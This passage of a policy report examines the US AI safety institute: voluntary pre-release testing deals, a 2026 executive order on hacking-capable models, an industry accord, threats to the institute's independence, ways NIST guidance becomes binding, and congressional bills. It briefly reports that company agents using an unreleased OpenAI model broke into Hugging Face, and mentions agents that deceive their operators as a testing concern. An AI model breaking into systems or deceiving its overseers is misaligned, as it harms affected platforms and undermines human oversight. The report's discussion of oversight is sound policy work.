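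## Access to models by voluntary agreement, and the institute's independence

The institute could download the Chinese models it reported on, but it needs the developer's consent to test a closed American model before release or with its safeguards off. No law requires developers to consent. The institute is also part of a department whose political leaders can replace the institute's director and change its instructions. Both companies and politicians can therefore put pressure on the institute, which could affect its reports.

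### What the companies signed

The first two agreements date from August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would research how to measure and reduce risks with each company, and would suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

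Early access lets a developer fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Later access is useful because developers keep updating their models and users keep finding new jailbreaks.

NIST's announcement omits most of the details a lawyer would want, including a minimum period for testing, a definition of a "major" model, a procedure for disagreements, who may publish the results, and what the institute must keep confidential. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could presumably withdraw at any time.

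In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with three more developers, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but it is unclear which terms changed.

The announcement was soon taken down. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been told to remove it because the White House was still working on an executive order about AI (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). The agreements seem to have survived. In July CAISI published scores for OpenAI and Anthropic models that it had tested with safeguards turned off.

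### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Officials had become more worried about AI that April, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it.

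The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, which might include a bank that wants to find the holes in its own software before criminals do.

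Under the order, the government's window opens at most 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though several news reports described it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to 50 banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the window would open on September 1 at the earliest. The order sets no minimum, so a window of two days would also comply.

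The order covers only hacking, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, but hacked no better than last year's models, would not be a covered frontier model. The institute's own agreements still matter because its mission includes chemical and biological weapons.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Agencies therefore can't use that section to make a developer wait for approval, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

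Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* attributes much of this restraint to David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar but remained an adviser. According to a source, Sacks pushed for the clause on licensing and secured the 30-day limit and voluntary participation, while some others wanted testing to be mandatory. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

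The order doesn't mention the institute, although the institute's main job is testing advanced models. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne told Axios. The three lead agencies have to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the process. But the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST when deciding whether a particular model is covered.

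### A framework that the public can't read

On August 4 the White House went through the framework with a group of AI companies. It had no plans to publish the text, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a source said the administration had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. The government reportedly wants models as close to launch-ready as possible and would keep them in high-security environments during the review, when even the developer's own employees would apparently have limited access.

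Keeping the benchmark questions secret makes sense, but it doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework. The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the names of the reviewers and the procedure that follows a bad result without helping hackers.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would read the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they also promised to work on preventing AI tools from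 hacking into systems in unintended ways.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord itself provides for auditors, which is a better idea because a rival has reasons to exaggerate a competitor's faults or to go easy on faults that it shares. But an auditor can only check whether a company's controls work as intended, and each company designs its own.

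| | Testing agreements | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Any developer that takes part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| What they offer | Models before and after release | Up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Who checks | The institute | The NSA and other agencies | External auditors and board committees |
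| Known penalty for leaving | None | None | None |

It isn't clear who checks that the companies keep these promises. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people and of a new official to oversee the accord. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). But as of November 8 the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press investigation *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

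### Four hard cases

Suppose a company called Halyard is about to release a model that is unusually good at hacking, and declines to let the government see it. The order sets no penalty for this, but *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. That puts real pressure on a company that sells to the Pentagon, but almost none on one that sells a homework helper to teenagers. The NSA would also struggle to decide whether Halyard's model was covered, because the agency couldn't run its benchmark on the model. The institute could test the public version on release day, but only with Halyard's filters on.

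Some critics worry more that companies won't feel free to decline. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Matt O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Both concerns are harder to assess if the public knows little about the framework.

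Halyard could also agree to testing but hand over the model on a Friday and release it on Monday. A weekend is long enough to run an automated benchmark, but not for people to do a thorough red-team exercise. An uplift study with 1,100 people in each group couldn't be done even in 30 days. Testing launch-ready models is more realistic, because results from an unfinished version may not apply to the finished one, but it leaves little time for repairs. Halyard might adjust a filter in a day, but removing a dangerous ability could take months of retraining.

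By then, Halyard's staff might also have been using the model for months. This is a serious gap, because a model can do damage before its release. Nolan points out that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform.

Suppose Halyard gives the institute three weeks, and the testers find that the model can take over a hospital's network by itself, but Halyard releases it anyway. Neither the order nor the agreements, as far as NIST has described them, would let the government delay the release. Officials could call Halyard's chief executive, warn hospitals or stop buying Halyard's products. Publishing the result would probably put more pressure on the company, but confidentiality terms might forbid this, and too much detail would help attackers. No company is known to have released a model over the institute's objection, but the public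 might never find out if one did, because the results are private.

A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights is outside these arrangements. The American and British institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 only a week after its release, but people had already downloaded copies that nobody could recall. The institute gains some freedom in such cases, because the developer can't punish it for a harsh report by withholding the next model.

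### Independence from the companies

The institute is independent if neither the companies it tests nor politicians can decide what it finds or publishes. Public funding helps make it independent of the companies, because it doesn't rely on fees from the developers it examines. A private auditor that Halyard hires under the September accord would have to worry about losing a customer.

But the institute has to worry about losing access. If it published a damaging report on Halyard, Halyard could send its next model late or not at all. That risk may be one reason the institute has published so little about American models, though there is no direct evidence that any company has threatened to delay or withhold a model.

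The institute also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. With so little money, the institute has to limit its testing to a few models and a few risks, and may need the developer's help to run the tests at all.

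OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. This is awkward because the institute tests OpenAI's models. But OpenAI may want competent testers, and the money would come from the government without giving OpenAI any control over the results.

Companies could also put pressure on the institute through politicians. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times reports. That is two and a half times the institute's annual budget. Nothing shows that the donation affected any test, but the institute is small and no law established it, so it has little protection if a donor complains.

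### Independence from politicians

The institute had two directors in 2026, and both had left by the end of July. The White House pushed out Collin Burns in the spring, four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic, according to The Hill, which PYMNTS cites in *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though The Hill reported that Fall's appointment was always temporary. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST, which had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier.

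A director's ties to a company can be a legitimate concern. Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, and the usual remedy is to make them sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. But Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time. If The Hill is right, Burns's removal looks more like political direction than protection from company influence.

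The institute's reporting lines have also become less clear. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior institute officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute.

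The institute is still formally part of NIST, but in November two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute.

An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one. If the Commerce Secretary orders the institute to drop a test, there may be a memo that Congress can demand, but a White House aide's suggestion in conversation that a report could wait until after an election may leave no record.

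### What did the institute stop publishing?

The Associated Press also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. Taken literally, this is too broad. NIST and the institute have published several items since Congress began asking:

- September 17: an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3;
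- October: guidance with the NSA and CISA on incidents during training and testing;
- November: a report on a workshop about AI incidents;
- November 24: a draft guideline on uplift studies, 16 days after the Associated Press report.

Only the first of these contains test results for a particular model. The others help people run tests, respond to accidents or measure uplift, but a hospital can't use them to find out whether a chatbot it plans to buy is safe.

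By early December, the institute had gone 11 weeks without publishing a new report on an individual model. It had also published none between December 2025 and May 2026, so the gap isn't unusual. Censorship or the loss of a director and other staff could explain the slow autumn equally well. The lack of reports on American models is stronger evidence of a problem, because it has lasted much longer.

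### The case for moving closer to the White House

Some people argue that working more closely with the president's staff could make the institute more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, according to ABC News. It also helps to have powerful officials aware of test results when companies are free to ignore them. If testers discovered that Halyard's model could take over hospital networks, a senior White House official could probably get Halyard's chief executive on the phone that afternoon, while a small office inside NIST might not.

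There is little sign of these benefits so far. Lutnick may have invited the two White House officials to help manage the institute in the spring, but the June order gave it no role. In November it still had a $10 million budget and no permanent director.

The institute could give the White House its results without letting officials edit them. Similarly, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the president's economic advisers its unemployment figures shortly before publication, but they can't change them. A fixed publication schedule also makes a missing report obvious. But these safeguards didn't stop Trump from firing the bureau's commissioner in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak job figures.

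### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST has damaged its reputation before by relying too much on another part of the government. In 2006 it published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

The method uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which one can "add" points together. It works roughly as follows:

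1. The generator keeps a secret number, s. It calculates sQ (Q added to itself s times) and outputs the x-coordinate of the result, except for the first 16 bits.
2. It then calculates sP and uses the x-coordinate of that point as its next secret number.
3. An attacker who sees the output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recover sQ.
4. If the attacker also knows a number d for which P = dQ, multiplying sQ by d gives sP. This reveals the next secret number, and the attacker can predict everything that follows.

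Working out d from P and Q would take impossibly long, but whoever chose the points could have chosen d first. The NSA supplied the points in the standard. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson warned of the danger in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately built in the weakness. Nobody outside the agency has shown that it kept d.

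That same month, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and it later removed the method from the standard. Outside experts who reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 urged the agency to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another point, which could have let the intruder read customers' encrypted traffic. The damage also extended to two unrelated NSA ciphers, which an international standards committee rejected in 2018, partly because some delegates no longer trusted the agency.

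The Dual_EC_DRBG affair involved an intelligence agency rather than a president, and a bad AI benchmark wouldn't let anyone read private messages. But the June order again makes a technical judgement depend on the NSA, and this time the method is classified. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the whole algorithm. To allow similar checks on the AI benchmark, the NSA could publish questions it no longer uses, or let outside experts with security clearances examine the current ones.

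## How voluntary guidance acquires legal force

NIST can't require companies to follow its AI documents, but people with legal power can attach consequences to them in five ways. The federal government can adopt a document for its own computers and purchases, and a state legislature can write it into law. A private standards body can turn it into a specification that contracts and regulations cite. A court can use it to judge whether a company was careful, and a consumer protection agency can act against a company that falsely claims to follow it.

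### Federal computers

Encryption is the clearest example of NIST guidance acquiring legal force. A federal statute, 40 U.S.C. 11331, directs the Commerce Secretary to prescribe standards for federal computer systems based on NIST's work. It makes the minimum security standards "compulsory and binding", though the president may reject or change the standards. National security systems follow separate rules.

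In August 2024 the Commerce Secretary approved three such standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone intercepts everything they send. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which show who sent a file and that nobody has altered it. Both should resist quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use.

An agency that needs a shared key has to use ML-KEM or another method that NIST has approved for the purpose. The same requirement applies to a contractor that runs a computer system for an agency such as the tax authority, but it doesn't apply to a bank.

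NIST can enforce this partly because the standards are exact. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, explains that vendors take their products to independent accredited laboratories, which use an automated system to check that a product implements the method correctly. By March 2026 the programme had validated 91 implementations of ML-KEM and 81 of ML-DSA. Nobody could check a hospital's use of the AI Risk Management Framework this way, because the framework lets the hospital decide how many missed cases of sepsis to accept. The Commerce Secretary could probably use the same statute to make an AI security standard compulsory for federal systems, but NIST would first need to write one precise enough to test against.

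When a standard is compulsory, any mistake in it also affects every agency at once. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks do, and even those are far beyond practical reach. But if NIST strengthened the standards by scaling them up, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed.

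NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it "remains confident in the security" of its standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. The panel also recommended continuing the transition, though it expects the attack to improve. It advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and it asked NIST to standardise more such methods. The final standard for one alternative, HQC, is due in 2027, according to SecurityWeek.

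Companies are adopting NIST's new encryption standards even though no law requires them to. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they would move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The two companies had separately found weaknesses in older encryption that don't affect the new standards.

### Federal purchasing

A contract can make a guideline binding without a new law. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, for example, recommends ways for companies to protect sensitive government information on their own computers. Defense Department contracts require companies to follow it, and a contractor that lies about doing so can be sued under the False Claims Act.

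In 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle a case involving its compliance with the publication. It had given itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company didn't correct its report for almost a year.

Purchasing rules for AI are much less developed. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on testing AI before agencies use it and for tools to measure its performance afterwards. The work supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try chatbots and other AI tools. CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk.

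The announcement mentions no new duty for vendors. But Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. If some 40 agencies look at the same test results before choosing a chatbot, vendors have a strong commercial reason to do well on the tests. GSA could go further and require conformity with a NIST document in its contracts. A vendor that falsely claimed to conform would then run the same risk that MORSECORP did.

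Some members of Congress want to give federal agencies less choice about using NIST's risk framework. In May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require agencies to use the framework for their own AI. The next month he proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have agencies follow AI standards based on it. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so members often attach other proposals to it.

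Lieu proposed to address the framework's vagueness in an earlier version of the amendment, dated August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would have required NIST to provide standards and guidelines that "enable conformity assessment", meaning they would have to be specific enough for someone to check whether an agency had met them.

The 2026 amendment apparently never came to a vote in the House. Members could offer only the amendments on the House Rules Committee's list, and House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor debate, lists none from Lieu. The House passed the defence bill in July. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. Negotiators can add language that neither chamber voted on, so the proposal may still be in that text.

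Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold report that the previous year's defence act instead requires the Defense Department to develop a standardised framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The department may borrow from NIST, but it must write its own framework.

### State law

Three states have tied their AI laws to NIST's work or to national standards, each in a different way.

| Law | What it refers to | Effect of the reference | Status |
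|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 24-205 (2024) | The latest version of NIST's risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Helps to show that a company's risk programme is reasonable; forms part of a legal defence | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Texas, HB 149 (2025) | The most recent version of NIST's companion on generative AI, or another recognised framework | Forms part of a legal defence | In force since January 1, 2026 |
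| California, SB 53 (2025) | "National standards", without naming NIST | Large developers must publish how they incorporate them | In force since January 1, 2026 |

Colorado's 2024 act gave NIST's framework the most weight. It required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as whom to hire, to run a risk management programme, and NIST's framework was one of the standards for judging that programme. A company that discovered and fixed its own violation also had a defence if it was following the framework. But legislators postponed the act and then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the required risk programme and the NIST defence.

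The Texas law bans a few deliberate abuses, such as building AI to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general enforces it. A company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's companion on generative AI. That document contains only suggestions, so it is unclear what substantial compliance means. A judge might count how many suggestions the company followed, or might look only at those relevant to the violation. A company that wants the defence would be wise to record which suggestions it rejected and why.

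Because Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, NIST can change the terms of a Texas defence by revising that document, without a vote by Texas legislators. A president who tells NIST to add or remove a subject could therefore affect state law too.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models and places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they incorporate national and international standards. The law doesn't specify which standards to adopt, but if a developer's framework includes a promise to follow a NIST guideline, breaking that promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

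SB 53 can also give federal guidance legal force through its rules on incident reporting. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting serious AI incidents if it is about as strict as the state's own rules, or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, but violating it counts as violating California law. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA seems unlikely to qualify because it leaves reporting to the government voluntary, but a later version with firm deadlines might.

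### Federal attempts to override the states

These links last only as long as the state laws do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

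Although an executive order can't cancel a state law, a lawsuit can pressure a state. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the act the following month. The lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason, because the governor and many legislators had wanted to change the act since it passed.

Only Congress could override the state laws all at once. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would suspend state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The suspension would likely cover California's duties on developers. Its effect on the Texas law is less clear,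 because that law covers people who use AI as well as those who build it. State laws on negligence and false advertising might survive, depending on the final wording, because they aren't specifically about AI.

### Private standards bodies

NIST hopes its draft on dataset documentation will become an international standard. NIST will first publish a final version and submit it to INCITS/AI, the American committee on AI standards. If INCITS/AI agrees, it will propose the text as a new project to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC.

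Each country, including the United States, has one vote in SC 42. A new project generally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and several of them must supply experts to work on it. Delegates then comment on successive drafts and vote again before publication. The whole process often takes about three years. Dunietz says in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST plans to submit its text "at an advanced stage", which could shorten the process, but delegates who had no part in the early work may want to revise the text. NIST expects to contribute heavily, and Amironesei and Dunietz say it doesn't expect to maintain its own version after handing the text over.

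SC 42 could therefore turn the profile's recommendation to describe filtering into a requirement, or delete the entry on personal information. The committee's standard would still be voluntary, but others could more easily make it binding. A bank, for instance, could require every supplier to follow it. Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulations' purpose. So a NIST draft could influence regulations in Brazil or Japan while remaining optional in the United States.

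SC 42's standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies pay auditors to certify that they meet it, and Colorado's original act named it alongside NIST's framework. Unlike NIST, ISO usually charges for its standards, so people who want to know what a supplier has promised may have to buy the text.

### Lawsuits over carelessness

Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. Courts in many states let a jury consider a voluntary standard as evidence of what careful companies do. Following or ignoring the standard doesn't by itself determine whether a company was negligent.

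The second half of that rule comes largely from a case about tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that met an undemanding NIST guideline could still be held liable if a simple additional check would have prevented the harm.

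Legislators can give a standard more weight than this. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or one of several alternatives. The law does not require businesses to follow the framework. The PROACTIV bill would offer AI companies similar protection to encourage them to search their training data for child abuse images.

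Ohio's approach gives companies a reason to follow the standard, but it shifts some of the losses caused by the standard's weaknesses to the public. If NIST's text leaves out an important precaution, a customer harmed as a result may receive no compensation.

### False claims to follow a standard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, including by falsely claiming to meet a standard. Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold dentists software that it advertised as protecting patient data with industry-standard encryption. The FTC alleged that the software used a weaker method than the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST recommends, and that the company had known this for years. The company agreed in 2016 to pay $250,000.

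No law required Henry Schein to use NIST's encryption in its product. The legal problem was that its advertisement could mislead dentists into thinking they had better protection than they did. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer protection laws.

AI guidance is harder to use in this way. Almost any company could truthfully claim to have considered NIST's risk framework. A company's claim that its documentation conforms to NIST's default dataset profile is much easier to disprove, because the profile has requirements.

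### Marlow leaves out the phone numbers

Suppose NIST finalises its document unchanged, and Marlow, which sells the TownTalk forum posts, advertises that its documentation conforms to the default dataset profile. A Marlow engineer has emailed her manager about phone numbers in the posts. The profile requires an entry on personal information that the provider knows about, but the manager leaves the entry out. A chatbot trained on TownTalk later gives a stranger the phone number of a woman who had posted about her illness.

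**Federal purchasing.** If a federal agency bought TownTalk for $2 million under a contract that required it to conform to the profile, the Justice Department could sue Marlow under the False Claims Act. The government could recover three times its loss, plus penalties. The loss might be the full $2 million if the agency couldn't use the data, or much less if it only had to delete the phone numbers. The engineer could also file the suit herself and keep a share of the money. If the contract didn't mention the profile, the government would find it harder to show that the false claim mattered to its decision to pay.

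The Texas AI law probably wouldn't apply, because Marlow didn't intend to cause any of the harms the law lists. California's training data law, AB 2013, covers the chatbot's developer but apparently not a company that only sells data. The developer must state whether its training data include personal information. If it relied on Marlow's documentation, it may have published a false answer, and California officials could ask it to explain.

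**Private standards.** Neither NIST nor ISO would punish Marlow, since neither polices claims of conformity. If an outside auditor had certified the documentation, the auditor could withdraw the certificate. If Marlow had promised conformity in the licence, the chatbot's developer could sue for breach of contract and might claim the cost of removing the numbers and retraining its model.

The woman could sue Marlow for negligence and offer the profile as evidence that a careful seller would have disclosed the phone numbers. But the profile requires only disclosure, so Marlow could have met it by writing "the posts contain phone numbers" and still sold the same data. She would have to show that the developer would have removed her number if it had known the number was there, and persuade a court that Marlow owed a duty of care to a stranger whose post it had copied.

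**Consumer protection.** The FTC would have the simplest case. It would need to prove only that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, not that Marlow meant to deceive anyone or that the woman came to harm. It could order Marlow to stop making the claim, though it usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. A state attorney general might be able to seek penalties, and a rival data seller that had lost customers could sue for false advertising.

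Most of these cases depend on Marlow having claimed that it conformed to the default profile. If it had claimed to follow only NIST's base template, a single line naming the dataset would have made the claim true. The FTC would have had no false claim of conformity to pursue if Marlow had claimed nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Marlow not to mention NIST unless a big customer insisted on conformity or a state offered legal protection for it.

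## Whether Congress should give the institute legal powers

Marlow's legal troubles would depend mostly on what it had promised. Congress could instead impose duties on AI companies whether or not they promise anything. In 2026, its members produced about a dozen bills, drafts and outlines on advanced AI.

These proposals would do three things that people often confuse: put the institute into law with a budget, make testing compulsory, and let the government block a release or a training run. If Congress only put the institute into law, the institute would be harder to abolish and could hire more testers, but Halyard, the company whose new model can take over a hospital's network, could still refuse to hand over the model. Compulsory testing would force Halyard to hand it over, but the company could still release it even if the tests went very badly. A blocking power would let officials stop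 the release, though without compulsory testing they might not learn of the danger in time.

### Putting the institute into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the main bill to establish the institute in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, and rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire.

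The amount of funding matters because good tests are expensive. An uplift study with two groups of 1,100 people would cost $4.4 million if each participant cost $2,000. That is almost half of the institute's present budget, about a fifth of a $20 million budget, and less than a twentieth of a $100 million budget.

A founding act would also stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the institute with a memo, but it would do less to protect the institute's independence. Under a related draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, so the White House could probably still force the director out. Congress could try to allow the director's dismissal only for good cause, but the Supreme Court's recent *Slaughter* decision, on the president's power to fire agency leaders, makes such protection less certain.

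The Obernolte–Trahan draft, released in June 2026, would have given the institute $100 million a year for three years and put it in charge of licensing private evaluators. It also included the three-year suspension of state laws on AI development, which made it far more controversial than the founding act alone. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the suspension a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

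In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't mention the institute. It would give the main powers to the Commerce Secretary and a new under secretary for AI security. Congress could therefore pass a founding act for the institute without giving it new powers, or give the new powers to someone else.

### Making testing compulsory

In autumn 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing of AI models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a programme in the Energy Department that would cover every developer whose model crosses a threshold of computing power. These developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market. The department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers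 and staff with security clearances.

OpenAI called in June 2026 for compulsory testing by the institute. This would be less of a burden on OpenAI than it might seem, because the company already submits its models voluntarily and its rivals would have to submit theirs too.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST set safety standards and that government and private testers check models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide as saying that government experts would be suited to tests for biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might know more about agents that deceive their operators. Cantwell's framework has no legislative text and does not yet specify penalties. Earlier that year, she co-sponsored a bill that would establish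 the institute in law but keep its testing standards voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets different duties for three groups of developers:

- Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must publish its safety rules and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows them.
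- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also hire a government-licensed evaluator, who judges whether the rules are good enough and reports at least every six months.

An auditor could find that a company follows its safety rules even if the rules are useless. The licensed evaluator is supposed to catch this, but only at the largest companies. The act doesn't require a government test, or a new outside test before each release.

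Two proposals go further. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. MONITOR would use independent organisations instead, but would ban the sale of advanced models without approval.

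### Blocking a release or a training run

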